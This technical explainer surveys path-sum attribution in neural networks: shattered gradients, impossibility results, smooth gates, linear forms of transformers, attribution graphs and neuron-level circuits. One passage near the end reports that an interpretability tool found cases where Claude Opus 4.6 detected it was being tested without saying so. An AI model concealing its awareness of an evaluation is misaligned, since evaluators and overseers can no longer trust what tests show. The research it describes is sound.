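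Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, used paths to work out how gradients at different inputs are related. They assumed that half the neurons in each layer are on for any input and that a quarter are on for both of two inputs. Over $L$ layers, a fraction $1/2^L$ of the paths is then active for one input, and $1/4^L$ for both. Random path weights are uncorrelated, so only shared paths make the two gradients similar. The correlation between them is the number of shared paths divided by the number active for one input:

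$$\frac{1/4^L}{1/2^L} = \frac{1}{2^L}.$$

With 24 layers, this is less than one in ten million. Balduzzi and colleagues also computed gradients for random networks with a single input, at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2. The gradient changed gradually from point to point with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, with no visible relation between neighboring points. Gradient×input, which multiplies these gradients by the inputs, would be just as erratic.

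Skip connections reduce the problem because a path that bypasses a layer stays active for every input. The correlation falls more slowly, as $(3/4)^L$. With batch normalization as well, it falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$. For such a network with 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if each block's contribution is scaled down to a tenth.

These results apply to networks before training. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to make gradients less noisy, but they leave open how the noise affects training. Satkiewicz and colleagues measured instability in the gradients of a trained ResNet-50, which suggests that much of the noise can remain.

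### Do the impossibility theorems apply?

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that complete and linear explanations can't in general beat random guessing. Their theorem covers methods that take a function, a baseline and an input, and return one number per feature. It requires completeness to hold for every model and every baseline, and the class of possible models to be rich enough to combine any behavior near the input with simple piecewise linear behavior elsewhere.

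A path sum doesn't fit this description because it depends on the network's wiring as well as its function, has one term per path, and adds up to the output itself. The table shows where the theorem applies.

| Explanation | Complete relative to every baseline? | Linear? | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient×input | No, the bias terms are missing | Yes | No |
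| Gradient×input on zero-bias networks | Only for a baseline of zero | Yes | No, and the class of models is too narrow |
| Full path sum | No, it has no baseline | Not defined, because it depends on the wiring | No |

Falling outside the theorem doesn't show that a method is good. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) presents a method for scoring the internal parts of language models and shows that its scores are neither complete nor linear. Only the differences between the scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes their sum but nothing else.

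For path sums, a simple construction leads to much the same conclusion as the theorem. The example network outputs 2 at (1, 2). We can make two new networks by adding either $+10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 2.5)$ or $-10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 2.5)$ to its output. The added neuron is closed at (1, 2), so its paths contribute 0 and the two networks have identical path contributions there. If $x_2$ rises to 3, the first network outputs 8 and the second outputs −2, so we can't determine from the contributions at (1, 2) whether this increase raises or lowers the output. The new neuron's threshold can be arbitrarily close to the input, so there is no fixed size of change below which the contributions predict the direction for all networks.

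However, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a given network and a small enough change, the plain gradient reliably detects whether the output responds to a feature. Gradient×input carries the same information unless the input is exactly 0, in which case it is 0 whatever the gradient is.

How small the change has to be matters in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They used each attribution method to predict whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but it was also close to random guessing on images.

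They recommend running the model on many changed inputs instead. For ten features and a model whose output changes no faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with no false alarms, more than 90% of the cases where a 5% change in the features moves the output by over 1%.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) addresses a different problem, which arises between models that compute different functions. When inputs are strongly correlated, equally good models can rely on different inputs, so a ranking of inputs that is faithful to each model can't stay the same across models. This problem affects even explanations that depend only on the function a network computes.

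Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether an explanation narrows down what the model could be. They call an explanation informative if the functions consistent with both it and the prediction are less able to fit random labels than those consistent with the prediction alone. A gradient isn't informative if the model could be any differentiable function, but it is if the possible models are restricted to those whose gradients are limited in size and change slowly. ReLU networks don't meet this condition because their gradients jump where a gate flips.

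Their other remedy, reporting how far around the input the explanation stays stable, suits path sums better. In the example at (1, 4), the nearest gate boundary is the line $x_1 + x_2 = 4$, about 0.7 away. Within that distance, the output is exactly $-2x_1 + 5$. Rescaling neurons or moving the input's zero doesn't change this distance, but adding redundant neurons can. Two canceling copies of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 4.9)$ would put the nearest gate boundary about 0.07 away without changing the function or the range over which the formula holds.

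## Smooth activations, attention and language models

A ReLU gate is either open or closed, but most current language models use smooth activation functions, whose gates can take any value in between. These models also contain attention and normalization, which multiply or divide one signal by another. Their outputs still equal a sum of path contributions, but there is more than one exact way to split an output among the inputs and biases.

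### Gates between 0 and 1

Google's Gemma 3 models use GELU, short for Gaussian error linear unit:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z \cdot \Phi(z),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The factor $\Phi(z)$ is a fractional gate. It is close to 0 when $z$ is very negative, 0.5 when $z = 0$ and close to 1 when $z$ is large. The soft pullbacks of Satkiewicz and colleagues use the same kind of gate, but only in the backward pass, so their terms don't add up exactly. A GELU network also uses it in the forward pass, so the path formula holds exactly, with fractions in place of zeros and ones. Swish, another common activation function, multiplies $z$ by $1/(1 + e^{-z})$ and works the same way. Wróbel and colleagues use this form to apply OMENN to networks that don't have ReLUs.

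A fractional gate is never exactly 0, so every path is active for every input. If the example network used GELU instead of ReLU, neuron $b$ would have a weighted sum of −1 and a gate of 0.159 at (1, 2), so it would output −0.159 instead of 0. The three paths through $b$ would then contribute about −0.16, −0.32 and +0.63 to the network's output. The network would also have no linear regions, because the gates change with every small change in the input.

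### The tangent line and its extra bias

Srinivas and Fleuret extend their identity to smooth functions in a different way. They replace the curve with its tangent line at the current $z$. The line's slope times $z$ goes to the incoming signal, and the constant that remains becomes an implicit bias, like the ones that batch normalization creates. (Wróbel and colleagues describe FullGrad as restricted to ReLU-type functions, but the FullGrad paper already contains this extension.)

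For GELU, the implicit bias is $-z^2\varphi(z)$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. It lies between −0.294 and 0. The table compares the two ways of splitting a neuron's output.

| $z$ | Output | Fractional gate: to the signal | Tangent line: to the signal | Tangent line: to a bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.159 | −0.159 | +0.083 | −0.242 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 1.083 | −0.242 |
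| 3 | 2.996 | 2.996 | 3.036 | −0.040 |

Both splits add up to the output in every row, so how to divide the output between input and bias is a choice. For a ReLU, the slope equals the gate and the constant is 0, so the two splits are identical.

Small differences at single neurons can change the sign of an input's total. With GELU, the example network outputs 3.15 at (1, 4), and the two methods divide it as follows:

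| | Fractional gates | Tangent lines |
|---|---|---|
| Total from $x_1$ | −1.84 | −2.10 |
| Total from $x_2$ | +0.63 | −0.29 |
| The network's own biases | +4.37 | +5.34 |
| Implicit biases | none | +0.20 |
| Output (rounded) | 3.15 | 3.15 |

With ReLU, the two paths from $x_2$ cancelled exactly. With fractional gates, the path through $a$ is stronger, because $a$'s gate is 0.999 and $b$'s is 0.841. With tangent lines, the path through $b$ is stronger, because the slope is 1.083 at $b$ and 1.012 at $a$.

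Tangent slopes are true derivatives, so they correctly predict that a small increase in $x_2$ lowers the output. Fractional gates predict a rise because they leave out the effect of $x_2$ on the gates themselves, but they need no extra constants. Fractional gates are better for dividing the whole output among the network's actual inputs and biases, while tangent lines are better for predicting the effect of a small change.

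### Holding a transformer fixed

Language models are built on the transformer architecture, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each layer updates these lists in two steps. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with one hidden layer, processes each position separately. Skip connections carry the signal around both steps, and normalization rescales it before each one.

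Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, observes that each of these operations has the form $A(x) \cdot x$, a linear map that itself depends on the input. If we run the model on a prompt and hold every $A(x)$ at its value for that prompt, just as we freeze ReLU gates, the resulting map is linear.

In attention, $A(x)$ contains the attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The output at a position is a weighted average of the values of the token there and the tokens before it. Suppose two tokens have values of 4 and 0 and attention weights of 0.25 and 0.75. The output is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 0 = 1, so the first token contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. If we blocked attention to the second token, the first token's weight would rise to 1 and the output would rise to 4. The second token therefore lowers the output by 3 even though it contributes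 0 to the sum, much like the closed neuron $b$ in the ReLU network at (1, 2).

Normalization divides a list of numbers by a measure of its overall size. We hold this divisor fixed and treat the numbers being divided as the signal, because the tangent line would give a useless answer. Doubling (3, 4) also doubles its divisor, so the normalized result stays the same. By the scaling argument that Srinivas and Fleuret used for ReLU networks, gradient×input then adds up to 0, and an implicit bias has to account for the entire result. Llama 3 and similar models normalize the signal just before computing next-token scores. If we treat the signal before this normalization as the input, the tangent line assigns essentially the whole output to a bias.

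Many MLPs require a further choice about how to divide a product among paths. In Llama 3, each hidden neuron multiplies two numbers computed from the same incoming signal, only one of which passes through Swish. If the Swish branch gives 2 and the other branch gives 3, the neuron outputs 6. Golden freezes the 2, so all 6 goes to paths through the other branch. Freezing the 3 instead would credit the Swish branch with all 6. The tangent line, with both branches free to vary, gives 6 to each branch and −6 to an implicit bias.

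Once we have frozen all these factors, the model's output for a prompt with tokens $0$ to $k$ is

$$y = \sum_{i=0}^{k} J_i\, x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and the matrix $J_i$ is the total of all paths from that token to the output. The formula has no bias terms because many open models have no biases in their linear layers. In models that do have them, each bias adds its own term, as in the version by Wróbel and colleagues for vision transformers.

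### Routes through attention heads

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues introduced the path view of transformers in 2021, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They studied small models that contain only attention. Each layer of such a model has several attention heads, which work side by side and have their own attention weights. With these weights fixed, a layer turns the signal $x$ into $x + Hx$, where $H$ is the sum of the linear maps of its heads. Two layers give

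$$(1 + H_2)(1 + H_1)\,x = x + H_1 x + H_2 x + H_2 H_1 x.$$

The first term skips both layers, the next two pass through one head each, and the last passes through a head in each layer. At each layer, a route either goes through one of the heads or skips the layer, so two layers of 12 heads give 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 routes. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has $33^{32}$, about $4 \times 10^{48}$, routes even without MLPs.

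In two-layer models, this analysis helped explain induction heads, which continue repeated text. If "Marin County" appeared earlier and the current token is "Marin", an induction head finds the earlier "Marin" and copies the token that followed it. To find that token, it relies on a first-layer head that marks each token with the one before it. This mark affects the induction head's attention weights, not the values it copies, so with attention frozen, the path sum shows "County" being copied but omits the first-layer head's role in finding it. Elhage and colleagues therefore expanded the attention scores into paths too, the transformer equivalent of writing a separate path sum for each gate.

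### One matrix per token

Golden extended the linear form to complete language models with MLPs and normalization. Arcadia Science (2025) traces this line of work to zero-bias ReLU networks.

To compute the matrices, Golden runs an unmodified model and takes derivatives while treating the attention weights, divisors and gates as constants. For Qwen 3 14B, the resulting linear form reproduced the output with a relative error below $10^{-13}$ in 64-bit arithmetic, while a linear form built from ordinary derivatives had a much larger error. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), covered models up to a compressed Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. It reported errors of about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit arithmetic.

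These errors come from rounding. The formula holds by algebra, so a tiny error confirms that the program is correct but can't show that the matrices are a good explanation.

The full result is also too large to read. For an eight-token prompt, the result for Llama 3.2 3B consists of eight matrices of 3,072 × 3,072 numbers, about 75 million numbers, which take around ten seconds to compute. Golden summarizes each matrix by its singular vectors, the pairs of input and output directions that it connects most strongly. A few pairs were enough to approximate each matrix. Across 100 short phrases, the stable rank, which measures how many directions a matrix uses strongly, averaged 1.06 for the first token in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B.

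For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most". Golden matched the strongest output directions to the model's vocabulary and found "most" and "first", both plausible continuations. The input directions matched words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and others with no clear connection to it. The linear form also works for the output of each layer. In Qwen 3 14B, recognizable concepts appeared by layer 25, first words for bridges and later coasts and places with well-known bridges.

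The size of a matrix's singular values is a poor guide to how much meaning its token carries. The first token's matrix had the largest singular values, but in Llama that token only marks the beginning of the text. Low rank also needs to be compared with a baseline, because the product of many random matrices tends to have a few dominant directions too. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several kinds of explanation method can give plausible-looking results even for networks with random weights. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. An untrained model with the same architecture would be a natural alternative here, since its frozen linear form is just as exact.

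Golden also used the matrices to change the text that models generate, which is more direct evidence that the matrices carry meaning. A matrix computed from the phrase "The Golden Gate" replaced part of the signal in a middle layer while the model continued an unrelated sentence. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B's text about a trip to Arizona included a plan to hike the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" trail in the Grand Canyon. Golden calls these pilot results, and they cover only a few examples.

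The linear form is exact only for the prompt that produced it. A ReLU network keeps the same formula throughout a linear region, but a language model's matrices change with even a small change in the input. Golden considers this less of a problem for language models, because their inputs are tokens and never vary continuously. But people who want to understand a prediction often ask what would happen if one word were different, and swapping a word is a large change that gives every token a new matrix.

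### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs divide the computation into smaller steps. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed them on an 18-layer language model in *Circuit Tracing*, and a companion paper applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method first replaces the MLPs with a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate them using units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and researchers hope each has a recognizable meaning, which many neurons seem to lack. In the cross-layer version used in *Circuit Tracing*, each feature reads the signal at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

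The transcoder imitates the MLP imperfectly, so the graph includes error nodes. If an MLP outputs 10 and the transcoder produces 8, an error node supplies the missing 2. Adding these nodes and freezing the attention weights and normalization divisors gives a local replacement model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes this model as behaving identically to the original, but only on the given prompt, because the errors are different for every prompt.

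Exactness is therefore no evidence that the transcoder is good. A transcoder that always output 0 would also give an exact graph, in which error nodes supplied the MLPs' entire output. An error node is like a bias that changes with the prompt. It adds to the sum, but the graph doesn't trace where its value came from.

Each connection in the graph, or edge, is a contribution. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds it from three parts, which the source's activation then scales:

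$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \cdot \left(d_s^{\top} J\, e_t\right).$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s$ is the direction it writes to, $e_t$ is the direction the target reads from, and $J$ is the frozen linear map between them. $J$ sums every route through attention heads and skip connections, so even a single edge can hide paths that cancel each other.

*circuit-tracer*, an open-source program for building these graphs, lists active features, error nodes and input tokens as sources of edges. The edges into a feature, plus its bias if it has one, add up to its weighted sum before the activation function. In the ReLU version of the example network at (1, 4), the edges into $c$ are +3 and −1, and its bias of 2 brings the sum to 4.

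An attribution graph thus explains every active feature with its own sum, like the separate path sums for gates. But it leaves out inactive features, so at (1, 2) it would show neither $b$ nor why $b$ was inactive. The graph also takes attention as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attended to one token and not another.

### How much of the graph is left

A full graph is too large to read and hard to store. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* keeps only the 7,500 most influential features for each prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, which studies a version of Gemma 3 that accepts images, removes edges below a threshold and has human experts work out the final circuit. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups related features automatically to reduce this manual work.

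What remains after pruning no longer adds up to the output, as with Lim and colleagues' selected paths. Ameisen and colleagues measure the quality of their graphs with two scores, replacement and completeness, which compare the influence that comes through features with the influence that comes through error nodes.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives an example of how little of a model's behavior a readable graph can retain. Researchers tested feature circuits by replacing everything outside the circuit with its average value, on a scale where the complete model scores 1 and a model with only average values scores 0. The circuits they interpreted scored 0.21. Removing the error nodes, which hold what the features leave unexplained, also severely disrupted the model, so the interpretable part depended on them.

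When the score is low, the remaining edges can still be correct, but they omit most of what produced the behavior, and some of the omitted parts may work against the ones the graph shows. Researchers can test the remaining edges with interventions. *circuit-tracer* lets them set a feature to any value and rerun the model to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

### Tracing the model's own neurons

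Tracing the model's own neurons also avoids error nodes, because the neurons compute the MLP's output exactly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that this takes no more units than tracing learned features. About 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or plural verb. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step from city to state, and changing them changed the answer. The method also doesn't require training a transcoder.

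Choosing the neurons still involves a convention. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) ranks neurons by an attribution score that doesn't pass credit back through later MLPs, so it underrates neurons that act mainly through those MLPs. Passing the credit back can count the same effect twice, once at an early neuron and again at the later neuron it acts through. In the example network at (1, 4), $a$ contributes 3 and $c$ contributes 4, but $c$'s 4 already includes $a$'s 3. The paper concludes that there is no clear unbiased choice.

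The choice matters much less for the strongest neurons than for the rest. The two rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. The final circuit in Pythia-1B, a small open language model, had 18 neurons, all in the top 35 by both this score and Integrated Gradients.

Whether people can understand individual neurons is a separate question. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), an essay from the company Goodfire, argues that they can understand most of them. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools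 and newer models, but the new estimate depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons with smooth gates are sparse in practice, although their gates never close completely. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a blog post about this work, reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most paths in such a model may therefore be technically active but contribute little. However, the increase is an average over text, so the weak activations could still matter for a particular prediction. The post also notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether these techniques work on models whose architectures are secret.

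### The shift away from complete accounts

Elhage and colleagues hoped to reverse engineer transformers, much like recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Anthropic's interpretability team pursued that goal for years by breaking models into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team has moved toward work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to obtain. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes tools that detect misbehavior from internal activity more urgent. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

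*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. The method trains one copy of a language model to describe a list of activations in words and a second copy to rebuild the list from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, it revealed cases in which the model had detected that it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output. Anthropic's article introducing the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says that attribution graphs have been informative but are still complex and need interpreting.

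A text description is easier to read than a graph, but it has no terms that add up to an output. It describes what a model represents at one point, not how earlier layers computed that representation. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey likewise doesn't consider such tools reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

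Researchers still use linear maps, but in averaged form. Anthropic's Jacobian lens reads out the concepts in a middle layer using a map averaged over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar activations, computes a separate map for each group and combines the maps using learned weights. Unlike Golden's matrices, which each apply to only one prompt, these averaged maps can be reused on any prompt, but they don't reproduce the model's output exactly.
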